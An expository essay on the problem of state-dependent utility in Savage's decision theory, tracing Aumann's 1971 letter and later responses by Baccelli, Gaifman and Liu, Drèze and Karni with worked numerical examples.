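# Aumann's 1971 letter to Savage and the problem of state-dependent utility

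## What did Aumann object to in Savage's theory, and what did Savage reply?

A man's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. A bookmaker offers him a choice between $100 if she lives and $100 if she dies, and he bets on her living. He might make that bet even if he thought she would probably die, because money would mean little to him without her.

The mathematician and game theorist Robert Aumann put a case of this kind to the statistician Leonard Savage in a letter of 8 January 1971. Savage's book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contains the classic theory of rational choice under uncertainty, in which a person's beliefs can be inferred from their bets, but the husband's beliefs cannot be inferred from his bet. Decision theorists now call this the problem of state-dependent utility. The value of a prize varies with how the world turns out,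 so a choice between bets reflects both what a person expects and what they would enjoy. The economist Jacques Drèze (1987) printed Aumann's letter and Savage's answer as an appendix to his chapter *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences*.

### Savage's framework

In Savage's theory, a *state* is one complete way the uncertain facts may turn out. Savage defined it as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed" (quoted in Modica 1991, *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*). A *consequence* is what the person ends up with, and Savage let it include "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned". An *act* is an option, and Savage describes it entirely by the consequence it gives in each state.

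His first example was about making an omelet. In the version in *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu 2015), John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and John must decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be rotten. He cannot keep it for later. The numbers in the table are invented utilities that measure how much John would like each consequence.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
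|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet: 10 | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed: 0 |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 9 | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 6 |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted: 6 | five-egg omelet: 7 |

The *subjective expected utility* of an act is the sum, over states, of John's own probability for the state times the utility of what the act gives him there. For an act f and states s₁ to sₙ,

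U(f) = P(s₁) × u(f(s₁)) + … + P(sₙ) × u(f(sₙ)).

If John gives the egg a 90 percent chance of being good, breaking it into the bowl scores 9, using the saucer scores 8.7 and throwing it away scores 6.1. At 80 percent, the scores are 8, 8.4 and 6.2, so he should use the saucer.

Savage started from a person's preferences among acts, without assuming any probabilities or utilities, and laid down seven axioms, P1 to P7, that a rational person's preferences ought to satisfy. He then proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximizing expected utility, with a single probability function over events and a utility function over consequences. *On rereading Savage* (2021) notes that the person need not be aware of either function. The probability function is unique only if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state.

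Savage infers a person's beliefs from their preferences between bets. If someone would rather receive the better of two prizes if it rains than if it snows, he infers that they think rain is more likely. The idea is that a bettor tries to profit from what they expect to happen, not to change what happens. Savage used two of his axioms to justify this inference. P4 requires that the size of the stakes make no difference, so someone who prefers to stake $100 on rain rather than snow must also prefer to stake $5 on rain. P3 requires that a person who prefers one consequence to another still prefer it on the supposition that any particular event occurs, unless that event is a *null event*, meaning that the person does not care what an act yields if it happens.

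P3 presupposes that we can tell which of two consequences a person prefers. Savage did this with *constant acts*, which give the same consequence in every state. A person prefers a swim to a game of tennis if they would choose the act that yields a swim in every state over the act that yields tennis in every state. Savage's proof also assumes that every consequence has a constant act that delivers it, though he never listed this assumption among the axioms. Peter Fishburn pointed out in 1970 that the proof depends on this assumption, and he and several later writers doubted it.

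### The two letters

Aumann's letter takes up pages 76 to 78 of Drèze's book. The case he sketched has become the standard example in the field, usually under the name of Mr. Smith. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) is built around this case and makes Mr. Smith a surgeon who knows the procedure, which gives his wife a reason to want his honest opinion of her chances. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas 2022) swaps the roles, so that the husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and his wife privately gives him a 10 percent chance of recovering within the year. These additions are not Aumann's, but they show why someone would want to know the belief itself and not just predict the next bet.

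Savage's formula assigns $100 a single utility and multiplies it by the probability of the state in which the money is paid. But $100 is worth less to Mr. Smith if his wife dies than if she lives. Someone who infers his beliefs from his bets while assuming a single utility will therefore attribute his preference for betting on her survival entirely to optimism.

Savage answered that the case describes the consequences in too little detail. As Baccelli presents the argument, Mr. Smith stands to receive either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", not just "$50". These are different consequences, and the theory allows a person to value them differently. Once the modeller describes them in full, each has one fixed value and the apparent counterexample disappears.

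Savage's reply to Aumann followed from the way he had defined consequences in his 1954 book. In an example from the book, a woman is going on a picnic with friends and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. She does not yet know whether they will picnic near water or near a tennis court. She could own the racket in every state, but whether she prefers it to the bathing suit depends on where the picnic is, so Savage did not count owning it as a consequence. The proper consequences were things like "a refreshing swim with friends", or sitting on a beach with a useless new racket while the friends swim. He suggested thinking of consequences as states of the person, in contrast to states of the world.

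He did not think it settled the matter, though. Modica quotes him as telling Aumann that the consequences he had described were "not ultimate", and that an ultimate analysis probably does not exist and might be cumbersome in any case. According to Tsakas, Savage also conceded that the problem was serious and said he would live with it until something better came along.

The remark about ultimate analysis connects with a worry Savage raised in the book. Strictly speaking, he wrote, a person makes only one decision, how to live, and a complete description of states and consequences would have to cover that grand decision. Real people divide it into smaller decisions, which Savage called small worlds, and describe each only as far as seems useful. He tried to say when a small world adequately represents the grand world, but found his own answer unsatisfactory because nobody could check it "without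 taking the grand world much too seriously". If no description is ever complete, a modeller who has added the wife's fate to the money cannot be sure that the value of the enlarged consequence is now fixed. Mr. Smith may also care whether she died in pain, or whether he had talked her into the operation.

### Money alone, or money and the wife's fate

Redescription works well in some cases. Modica's example of a good Savage consequence is "getting pleasantly wet", which a person can do by taking a cold shower in hot weather or a hot shower in cold weather. The person ends up in the same condition either way, so we can imagine a constant act that delivers this consequence in every state, namely taking whichever shower suits the weather.

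Nothing similar is available to Mr. Smith. If the consequence is just money, a constant act is possible, since a bookmaker can pay $100 in every state, but the value of the $100 varies with the state, which was Aumann's complaint. If the consequence is "she lives and I have $100", its value is fixed, but a constant act would have to deliver it even in the state in which she dies. No such act is possible, and it is hard to know what Mr. Smith could mean by preferring it to something else.

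Most acts are impossible once the consequences include the wife's fate as well as money. Suppose there are two states (she lives, she dies) and two sums ($0 and $100). If the consequences are only sums of money, there are four acts, all of them possible. Adding her fate gives four consequences and therefore sixteen acts. Twelve of these are impossible because they put a living wife in the state where she dies, or a dead one in the state where she lives. The twelve include all four constant acts. In general, with n states, only one act in nⁿ is possible, which is one in ten billion when there are ten states.

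A defender of Savage can say that the theory concerns an idealized person, who with enough imagination could rank impossible acts along with possible ones, and that decision theory is full of hypothetical cases anyway. In *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, Gaifman and Liu (2017) use Savage's omelet example against this defence. The theory requires a constant act for each consequence, one that produces it in every state, so some act must produce a six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. John can perhaps imagine this miracle, but he would also have to take it seriously enough to rank it against washing a saucer and give it a utility on the same scale. The same problem affects all three consequences in the table's middle column. None can occur if the sixth egg is rotten, because two require six good eggs and the third requires wasting a good egg. The difficulty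 therefore arises in everyday decisions as well as in deathbed cases.

Replacing the six-egg omelet with a sum of money that John values equally, and that someone could give him in either state, does not help much. Gaifman and Liu doubt that this equivalence has a clear meaning for a man in the middle of cooking. They add that the great attraction of Savage's system is that it can evaluate things other than money. The substitution is even less suitable for Mr. Smith, because the value of money itself changes for him from one state to another.

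Baccelli also objects that redescribing consequences makes P3 and P4 untestable. Savage offered these axioms as conditions that a person's preferences might or might not meet. But if every consequence includes its state, no consequence can occur in two states among the acts that are really possible, so no possible choice can violate either axiom. The modeller has then ruled out state-dependent utility by a convention of language. Yet economists who study insurance routinely let the value of money depend on a person's health, and they see no paradox in it. This objection is separate from the one about impossible acts, because it would stand even if Mr. Smith could easily rank impossible acts.

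The impossible acts also matter for anyone trying to infer people's beliefs from their behaviour, since nobody can offer these acts in an experiment. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* considers three ways of handling them and finds each unsatisfactory because it limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs.

### Doing with fewer constant acts

Gaifman and Liu's remedy keeps most of Savage's axioms but drops the assumption that every consequence has a constant act. They prove that two constant acts, one better than the other, are enough as long as each act has only finitely many possible consequences.

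The better constant act, c₁, has utility 1, and the worse one, c₀, has utility 0. Savage's method derives probabilities from bets that give c₁ if an event happens and c₀ if it does not, so this part of the theory never needed more than two constant acts. Gaifman and Liu add a way to find utilities for everything else. They value the six-egg omelet only in the state where it can exist, so John never has to imagine one made with a rotten egg. They consider an act that gives him the omelet if the egg is good and c₀ if it is rotten, and look for a bet between c₁ and c₀ that he likes exactly as much. If he thinks the egg is 80 percent likely to be good, and is indifferent between the omelet act and a bet that gives a 40 percent chance of c₁ and otherwise c₀, the omelet has utility 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. Repeating the procedure for each consequence of an act, and weighting the resulting utilities by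 the consequences' probabilities, gives the act's expected utility.

The restriction to finitely many consequences limits the method, though Gaifman and Liu extend it to some acts with infinitely many. Savage had considered such a restriction and admitted that it would make almost no practical difference, since one can round the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond and still have a finite list. He rejected it because the same reasoning would remove infinite sets from all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his system has a philosophical purpose, to say what subjective probability is, and that the choices a human being could face are enough for this purpose. They seem to be right about this.

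Gaifman and Liu have removed the miracles from Savage's theory, but their proof does not solve the problem of Aumann's husband. All the probabilities come from bets in the two chosen prizes, so they reliably reflect his beliefs only if the difference in worth between those prizes is the same to him whether his wife lives or dies. The formal test for a pair of constant acts is weaker, requiring only that he prefer the same one whatever event he supposes to have happened. A sure $100 and a sure $0 pass if he would still rather have the money as a widower, but bets in those sums can misrepresent his beliefs if her death would change how much the money is worth to him.

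Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory avoids constant acts more thoroughly, because it assigns values to propositions, such as "she lives and I have $100", rather than to a separate set of consequences that can be paired with any state. Gaifman and Liu regard it as a different kind of system, with serious problems of its own.

Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020), in *States and Contingencies*, trace the difficulty to the requirement that a state settle every uncertainty. This requirement gives the theory much of its power, but it can make the preferences that the axioms describe impossible to observe. They therefore introduce *contingencies*, which may leave some uncertainties unsettled. They choose these so that an observer could, at least in principle, see how a person ranks options whose payoffs depend on them. States and contingencies coincide in simple problems, but in harder ones the modeller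 must give up either the full description or the observable choices. An earlier version, *States and Eventualities*, concludes that there are limits to defining a mental concept such as belief by observed choice.

In Mr. Smith's case, the contingencies can be the success and failure of the operation, and the outcomes can be sums of money. A bookmaker could offer Mr. Smith all the resulting bets and watch which ones he takes. The money would still be worth less to him if the operation failed.

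## Why can bets misreport what a person believes?

How misleading Mr. Smith's bets are depends on how his wife's death would change the value of money to him. Baccelli considers four possibilities. In each, he stipulates what Mr. Smith believes, assumes Mr. Smith chooses bets to maximize expected utility, and checks whether Savage's method recovers the belief. The prizes range from $0 to $100, and if his wife lives, Mr. Smith's utility for $x is x.

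| Husband | Utility of $x if she dies | His probability that she lives | What Savage's method yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | no consistent ranking of events |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | her death ranks below an impossible event |
| Devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | she is certain to live |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | she has a 2/3 chance of living |

The results depend on the exact content of P3 and P4. Here, xEy is the act that gives x if event E happens and y if it does not. The symbols ≽ and ≻ mean "at least as good as" and "better than" in the person's ranking. A consequence written alone stands for its constant act.

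- **P3:** if E is not null, then x ≽ y exactly when xEh ≽ yEh, for all consequences x and y and every act h.
- **P4:** if x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then xEy ≽ xFy exactly when x′Ey′ ≽ x′Fy′, for all events E and F.

Under Savage's postulate P3, a person ranks prizes the same way given any non-null event, and under P4, the person ranks events the same way whatever prizes are at stake.

### Husbands whose bets break the axioms

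Without his wife's support, the cautious husband would avoid risks he now takes. The square root represents this because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Suppose he gives a probability of 1/10 to her being home within the week, which can happen only if she lives. A bet that pays $100 if she is home by then has an expected utility of 10, while a bet that pays $100 if she dies has an expected utility of 5, half the square root of 100. He chooses the bet on her quick return, as if he thought it more likely than her death. If the prize is $9 instead, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 1.5, and he chooses the bet on her death.

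P4 forbids this switch. His probabilities stay the same, but an observer can't infer from his bets which events he thinks more likely, because the ranking his bets imply changes with the stake. He is not being irrational. Baccelli argues that P4 is a condition for the measuring technique to work, not a requirement of rationality. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti had earlier shown how to infer the probabilities of people who are neutral towards risk. Savage extended the method to people with any attitude to risk, provided they keep the same attitude in every state.

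The ascetic husband would turn to prayer if his wife died, and every dollar would then be a burden. He thinks she has a 2/3 chance of living, so a sure $1 is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to him, and he prefers it to a sure $0. Supposing that she dies, he prefers the $0, which violates P3. His ranking of events does not depend on the stakes, so he satisfies P4, but no probabilities could match the ranking. A $1 bet on her death is worth −1/3 to him and a $1 bet on something impossible is worth 0, so he would appear to think her death less likely than the impossible.

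Baccelli compares P3 to a rule that a group may prefer one thing to another only if every member does. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) derive an equivalent form of the axiom that looks more innocent. In this form, one act is at least as good as another if its consequence is at least as good whatever happens, and better if its consequence is also better on some non-null event. But "as good" here refers to the person's ranking of constant acts, and the ascetic husband would not keep to that ranking if his wife died.

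Baccelli's 2017 article wrongly describes P3 as the only axiom this husband violates. Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, proved that Savage's other axioms imply P3, so anyone who violates it must violate another as well. The husband also violates P7, which Savage needed only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Roughly, P7 forbids preferring an act f to an act g if f is worse than every consequence of g taken as a sure thing. The ascetic husband likes a sure $0 less than a sure $1 or a sure $100. Yet he prefers the sure $0 to an act that gives $1 if his wife lives and $100 if she dies, which is worth 2/3 − 100/3, or about −33. For acts with finitely many possible consequences, Savage's theorem does not need P7, and P3 is then a separate requirement.

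### Husbands whose bets look normal

Nothing would matter to the devastated husband after his wife's death, so he gains nothing from a bet that pays only if she dies. Her death is therefore a null event, and Savage's theorem gives null events a probability of 0. An observer would conclude that he is certain she will live, even though he thinks her chances are even. Because his preferences satisfy every axiom, the observer could not detect the error from them.

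An event can be null because the person is sure it will not happen, which Baccelli calls the *cognitive* reason, or because they do not care what they receive if it does, which he calls the *conative* reason. Savage treats every null event as cognitively null, although both reasons lead to the same choices.

If his wife died, the downhearted husband would carry on with his life but enjoy everything half as much. He too satisfies every axiom and thinks her chances of survival are even. A $100 bet on her survival is worth ½ × 100 = 50 to him, and a $100 bet on her death is worth ½ × 50 = 25.

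A natural way to check his opinion is to compare these bets with bets on something whose probability everybody knows. Offer him $100 if a fair coin, unconnected with her fate, lands heads. He gives heads and her survival the same probability, but he values the coin bet at only

½ × (½ × 100 + ½ × 50) = 37.5.

He therefore prefers the bet on survival. It never pays out in the state where money is worth half as much to him, whereas half of the coin bet's wins occur in that state.

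If a wheel that wins with probability r replaces the coin, a $100 bet on the wheel is worth 75r to him. When r is 2/3, this equals 50, the value of a $100 bet on her survival. He is then indifferent between the two bets, so Savage's method gives 2/3 as his probability that she will live. The same method gives 1/3 for her death, since 75 × 1/3 = 25. The two figures add up to 1, as probabilities should, and together with a utility of x for $x in both states, they predict every bet he makes.

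### Many beliefs behind the same bets

The downhearted husband is an instance of a general result, for which Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a one-line derivation. Suppose that a person's choices fit a probability function p and a utility function u that is the same in every state. To keep the algebra simple, let there be finitely many states, none of them null. Take any other probability function q that gives every state a positive probability. Then for every state s and consequence x,

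p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x).

The product of the last two factors is a new utility function, u_s(x) = [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x), which varies with the state. When we sum over the states, every act has the same expected utility under q and u_s as under p and u. Both pairs therefore rank all acts identically, so no choice can be evidence for one pair over the other. Preferences that satisfy P3 and P4 under the first description also satisfy them under the second, because they are the same preferences.

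In the downhearted husband's case, the observer's p is 2/3 for survival and 1/3 for death. If q gives each 1/2, the utilities become 4x/3 if she lives and 2x/3 if she dies. A dollar is then worth twice as much with her as without her, which is how Baccelli set up the case. Other values of q fit his bets equally well:

| Probability that she lives | Value of a dollar if she lives, relative to its value if she dies |
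|---|---|
| 10% | 18 times as much |
| 50% | twice as much |
| 2/3 | the same |
| 90% | two-ninths as much |

A man who thinks his wife will probably die, and who would have little use for money without her, can place the same bets on her survival as a man who is confident she will live but would badly need money if she died.

Baccelli's *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021) identifies exactly which probability functions are admissible when there are null states. They must give every non-null state a positive probability, but they may give a null state any probability below 1, including 0. This is because a person's bets don't reveal the probability of a state in which their utility is constant, as with the devastated husband. With finitely many states, we could attribute the same beliefs to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms. Two people who bet heavily on opposite sides of an election might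 both think each side equally likely to win, and differ only in how much money would matter to them under each winner.

None of this contradicts Savage's uniqueness theorem, which covers only descriptions that use one utility function for all states and does not fix that function's zero point or unit. Savage did not prove that the person's utility is the same in every state. Without that assumption, Baccelli concludes, the bets justify only the claim that the person gives non-null events a probability above zero, and not, for example, the claim that "he thinks she is more likely to live than to die."

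Stricter axioms would not help, because both descriptions represent the same preferences, so any condition on preferences holds for both or fails for both. The statistician Teddy Seidenfeld and his co-authors therefore called state-independent utility "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts". Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006) likewise calls the attribution of state-independent utilities arbitrary and untestable, because scaling utility up or down in one state has the same effect on choice as a change in belief.

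Frank Ramsey, who proposed a theory of this kind before Savage, started from an event that he called ethically neutral. Some of his successors identify such an event by the person's bets. Suppose that, for any prizes x and y, someone is indifferent between a bet that gives x if the event happens and y if it does not, and the same bet with the prizes reversed. These successors conclude that the person gives the event a probability of 1/2. But a downhearted husband would pass this test if he gave his wife a 1/3 chance of living and valued any prize half as much if she died. A prize on her survival would be worth 1/3 of its full value to him, and the same prize on her death would be worth 2/3 of half its full value, which is also 1/3. Ramsey himself required that the person not care whether the event happens. Baccelli objects that this requirement assumes away the state-dependence it was supposed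 to rule out.

We can learn more about utility than about belief from the bets. As Baccelli points out, each alternative description multiplies the utilities in a given non-null state by a positive number, which preserves how the person ranks consequences there, how the differences between them compare, and how averse the person is to risk. But we can't work out the probabilities without knowing how much a dollar in one state matters compared with a dollar in another, and the bets don't reveal this.

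### What choices can show about state-dependence

A person can have *state-dependent utility* without having *state-dependent preferences*, which show up in choices. Suppose the cautious husband can choose between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the options apply only when his wife lives, he takes the gamble, since its expected utility is 50 and the sure $40 has a utility of 40. If they apply only when she dies, he takes the sure $40, since its utility is about 6.3 and the gamble's is 5. His choices show that his preferences depend on the state. The downhearted husband takes the gamble in both cases. His wife's death would halve the utility of both options without changing which he prefers, so his preferences are state-independent although his utility is not.

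Economists can still model the cautious husband's choices. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, drop P4, keep the rest of Savage's system, and assume that the prizes are money and that more is always better. The last assumption excludes the ascetic husband. They give each state its own value function V_s, which represents probability times utility without separating the two, and score an act by adding the values of its payoffs across states. The cautious husband's functions are x/2 if his wife lives and √x/2 if she dies, and these predict all his bets, including the switch between $100 and $9.

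Wakker and Zank's main technical result extends this method to infinitely many states, where the usual sum is not available. They also show that a person can learn from evidence without having probabilities separate from utilities. Someone who rules out certain states ignores what acts would have yielded there and compares the values that remain. Wakker and Zank accept that probability and utility are inseparable and do not try to recover beliefs.

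### Which currency is constant?

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) gave an example, retold by Baccelli, of bets in two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the event in question. Suppose a crown will be worth $1 if a bill passes and $2 if it fails. A woman whose utility is proportional to the number of dollars she has is indifferent between winning $100 if the bill passes and winning $100 if it fails. An observer who offers her bets in dollars infers that she thinks the bill has an even chance of passing.

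A second observer offers her bets in crowns. She now prefers to bet that the bill will fail, because 100 crowns will be worth $200 if it fails and only $100 if it passes. She is indifferent when the observer offers 200 crowns if the bill passes against 100 if it fails, so he infers that she gives the bill a 1/3 chance of passing. Her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms in both currencies. The observers disagree because each assumes that his own currency has the same value in every state. The second observer treats a sure 100 crowns as a constant act, but the first would call it a bet that pays $100 or $200.

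Finding a currency that buys the same goods whether or not the bill passes would not settle the matter, because we would still have to assume that the goods are worth the same to the person in both cases, and they may not be. A good dinner costs the downhearted husband the same whether his wife lives or dies, but he enjoys it half as much if she dies.

### Are the inferred probabilities a harmless convention?

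The economist Edi Karni calls state-independent utility a convention that the axioms do not imply. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* says the convention treats constant acts as "constant-utility acts" and that no observed choice could refute it.

The defence of this convention is that if two descriptions predict the same choices, we may as well use the one with a single utility function and call its probabilities the person's beliefs. An economist who wants to forecast how the downhearted husband will bet can record his probability as 2/3 without making the forecast less accurate. Baccelli accepts this defence as far as prediction goes.

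Whether bets can misreport beliefs depends on what we take beliefs to be. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contrasts constructivism with realism and defends a form of realism. Constructivists hold that preferences are fundamental and that probabilities represent them, so two descriptions that fit the same preferences do not really conflict. Realists hold that beliefs are psychological states that help to cause preferences. On their view, a husband who thinks his wife's chances are even and would enjoy money half as much without her has a different psychology from one who thinks her chances are 2/3 and would enjoy it just as much, even though both would make the same bets.

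A realist can still allow that some differences between descriptions are only notation, such as measuring probability from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. The switch from p to q is more than a change of notation, because it multiplies utility by 4/3 in one state and by 2/3 in the other, whereas a change of units applies the same conversion everywhere. The switch can also reverse the order of two events, so that the one the person supposedly thought more likely becomes the less likely.

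The practical objection to the convention comes from cases like that of the surgeon's wife, who may rely on her husband's opinion to decide whether to have the operation. He thinks she has an even chance, but an analyst who relies on his bets would tell her that her chance is 2/3. Baccelli gives a similar example of a political expert who expects a certain candidate to win but thinks the victory would be such a disaster that she would not care about any money she won on it. Her bets would mislead a client who relied on them for a forecast. Insurers face the same problem with rare catastrophes, because they have little data and must rely on experts.

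A constructivist could reply that Mr. Smith has no opinion apart from his preferences, so the 2/3 leaves nothing out. But then the answer to his wife's question would change with the analyst's convention, even if his bets stayed the same. That is hard to accept when her life may depend on the answer. She could ask him directly, but economists have generally preferred to infer beliefs from choices, partly to make sure that people are prepared to act on them.

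The convention can also harm someone who cares only about behaviour. Grant and Karni (2005), in *Why Does It Matter That Beliefs and Valuations Be Correctly Represented?*, consider an employer, or *principal*, who designs an incentive contract for an agent. If the principal relies on the probabilities and utilities that the standard theory attributes to the agent, and these differ from the agent's real ones, the contract may lead the agent to act against the principal's interests. The proof that rival descriptions predict the same choices applies only to people who bet on events they cannot affect, but an agent can often affect the outcome.

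## Can a person's influence over an event reveal their beliefs?

Suppose Mr. Smith will nurse his wife after her operation, and his care affects her chances of survival. A large enough bet on her death would tempt him to be careless. Economists call this *moral hazard*, a term from insurance, where someone who has insured a house for more than its value may stop worrying about fire. Decision theorists usually exclude such cases because a bettor who can affect the result seems a poor source of evidence about how likely it is.

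Drèze took the opposite view. In 1961, as Baccelli quotes him, he wrote that we can define an event's subjective probability precisely "only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker". People who can affect an event have to choose between states, and their choices show how good each state is to them once they count the payoffs. Ordinary bets don't reveal this comparison, because people betting on events they cannot affect never have to choose between states.

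### Learning early which act one holds

Drèze later presented his theory as a modification of one that Frank Anscombe and Aumann published in 1963, in which the consequences of an act can be lotteries with known probabilities. They assumed an axiom called *reversal of order*. Under this axiom, if a coin toss will decide which of two acts a person holds, the person does not care whether the toss happens before or after the true state becomes known.

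Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, uses an Olympic archer to show why the timing of a random draw can matter under moral hazard. A coin toss will decide whether the archer receives $100,000 for winning his event or for losing it. If he plans to aim for whichever result carries the prize, he will insist on seeing the coin before he shoots. Timing matters in the same way when a tax office draws its sample of returns to audit only after people have filed. A taxpayer who knew the result in advance could prepare detailed records only if they were needed.

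Drèze therefore weakened the axiom. A person may prefer the early toss or be indifferent, but may not prefer the late one, since anyone who learns the result early can ignore it. Drèze called two acts *equipotent*, a term Savage had suggested to him, if learning the result of a draw between them early has no value. An act is *omnipotent* if it is equipotent with every other act.

The resulting theory gives an act f the value

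V(f) = the maximum, over all p in Π, of p(s₁) × u₁(f(s₁)) + … + p(sₙ) × uₙ(f(sₙ)).

Here Π is the set of probability functions that the person can bring about by behaving in different ways, and u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions for the n states. For each act, the person behaves in whatever way makes its expected utility highest. Π is *convex* (it contains every mixture of its members) because the person can choose at random between two ways of behaving. It is also *closed* (it includes its boundary), so a best way of behaving always exists. The observer sees how the person ranks acts and lotteries over acts, but not how the person behaves afterwards.

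In *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, Drèze proved the theorem for a utility function that is the same in every state. He extended it to state-dependent utility in *Decision theory with moral hazard and state-dependent preferences*, the essay to which he attached the letters. Drèze and Rustichini (2000) surveyed the field and proved a general version of the theorem in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*.

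The simpler proof relies mainly on the weakened axiom. If early news never hurts, the average value of two acts is at least as high as the value of an act that mixes their payoffs state by state, so V is a convex function of the utilities an act yields. Drèze also assumed that constant acts are omnipotent, because someone who will get the same prize whatever happens has no reason to affect the result. Together these conditions make V the maximum of a family of linear functions whose coefficients are the probabilities in Π. But constant acts are not omnipotent for Mr. Smith, who wants his wife to live even if no money is at stake.

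### Recovering the husband's beliefs

The numbers in this example are invented, and payments are in thousands of dollars. Through his care, Mr. Smith can set his wife's chance of survival anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet pays him *a* if she lives and *d* if she dies. His utility is *a* + 50 if she lives and *d*/2 if she dies, so he values her survival for itself and enjoys money half as much without her. He chooses 0.6 when *a* + 50 is greater than *d*/2 and 0.4 when it is less.

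| Payment if she lives (a) | Payment if she dies (d) | Chance of survival he chooses | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 36 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.6 | 32 |
| 0 | 200 | 0.4 | 80 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.4 | 84 |
| 0 | 210 | 0.4 | 83 |

The observer knows the payments and the values of V, but not the third column. Before the switch, each extra $1,000 that Mr. Smith receives if his wife lives adds 0.6 to V, and each extra $1,000 he receives if she dies adds 0.2. After the switch, these amounts are 0.4 and 0.3.

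Each marginal value is the probability of a state multiplied by the utility of extra money in that state. The switch changes the probabilities but not the utilities, so the utilities cancel when we divide the later value by the earlier one. If p is her chance of survival before the switch and q is her chance after it,

q/p = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 and (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 0.3/0.2 = 3/2.

The first equation gives q = 2p/3. Substituting this into the second gives 1 − 2p/3 = 3/2 − 3p/2, so p = 0.6 and q = 0.4. An extra $1,000 therefore has a utility of 0.6/0.6 = 1 if she lives and 0.2/0.4 = 1/2 if she dies. The observer has recovered both probabilities and the effect of her death on the value of money, without assuming that money is worth the same in both states.

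The switch also shows how much he values her survival. It happens when the two states are equally good to him, so having her alive with no money is as good as having $100,000 without her. A bet that pays nothing if she lives and $100,000 if she dies is omnipotent for him, and an observer could find it by checking when he stops caring about early news. Savage had to assume that certain acts have the same utility in every state, but here the observer can discover such an act.

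The derivation works only if the observer measures V in the same units before and after the switch. Drèze does this with lotteries over acts. A bet of $100,000 on his wife's survival is worth 90 to Mr. Smith, and a bet of $200,000 on her death is worth 80. A coin toss between them is worth 85 if he sees the result at once, so any bet he likes exactly as much as the toss is also worth 85. If he sees the result only after her fate is known, he must choose one level of care for both bets, and the toss is worth only 80.

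The rates at which he trades money in one state for money in the other would not be enough to reveal his beliefs. Before the switch, he values $1 if she lives as much as $3 if she dies, and after it, as much as $1.33 if she dies. A man who enjoyed money equally in both states would trade at the same rates if he thought her chance of survival was 3/4 before the switch and 4/7 after it.

The payoffs must also be large enough to make Mr. Smith switch. If the observer never offers more than $100,000 on his wife's death, he keeps her chance of survival at 0.6, and his bets look like those of a man who puts that chance at 3/4 and values money equally whether she lives or dies. A husband who would not endanger his wife for any sum never switches, so the method reveals no more about his beliefs than ordinary bets do.

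Drèze also assumes that a person cares about how they behave only for its results. Suppose instead that nursing tires Mr. Smith, and that the utility he loses rises steadily from zero when her chance of survival is 0.4 to 5 units when it is 0.6. With no payment if she lives, he would switch at $50,000 instead of $100,000. An observer who ignored this loss would still get the probabilities right, but would think he valued her survival half as much as he does. Drèze also sets aside cases in which the stakes change what a person can do, as with a nervous archer who shoots worse when the prize is large.

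### Karni's observable actions

Edi Karni's later theory allows for such costs, but the observer has to see what the person does as well as how they bet. Karni had earlier relied on hypothetical preferences, and he turned to actions to work only from real choices. In *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, Karni (2007) gives the example of someone who starts a diet and exercise regimen to reduce the risk of a heart attack and buys health and life insurance at the same time. The regimen is an *action*, the person's later state of health is an *effect*, and the insurance policy is a bet on the effect. The person ranks pairs, each made up of an action and a bet.

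Karni assumes that an action can change how likely an effect is, but not how strongly the person prefers one sum of money to another once the effect has occurred. Under this assumption, giving up butter may make a heart attack less likely, but it does not change how much $1,000 is worth to the person after a heart attack.

Karni acknowledges that in the first version of this theory, from 2006, the probabilities still depended on an arbitrary choice of scale. An analyst could rescale probabilities and utilities, as in Savage's theory, if they also applied a separate correction to each action. Karni therefore added new information, such as a test result, to the theory. The person uses this information to update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, and keeps the same tastes.

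An analyst who starts with the wrong probabilities must update those when news arrives. The old corrections may then fail, because the same news can change the probabilities by different proportions under different actions. When they do, the analyst wrongly predicts how the person will rank some pairs of actions and bets. Karni proves that only one set of probabilities fits all the choices if the possible news is varied enough to rule out every wrong set.

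He illustrates the practical danger with a boat owner who hires a skipper to train a crew for a race against two other boats. The owner knows how the skipper ranks contracts but not that the skipper cares about winning for its own sake, so the owner attributes the wrong probabilities to the skipper. The first contract works anyway. But if one of the other boats withdraws, the owner may offer a new contract that the skipper accepts and responds to with light training, when the owner wanted hard training.

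In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni asks people to rank complete plans, which specify an action and a bet for each piece of news they might receive. For example, a woman taking a genetic test for a mutation that raises her risk of ovarian cancer might plan, for each result, whether to have her ovaries removed and which insurance to choose. The surgery would lower her risk.

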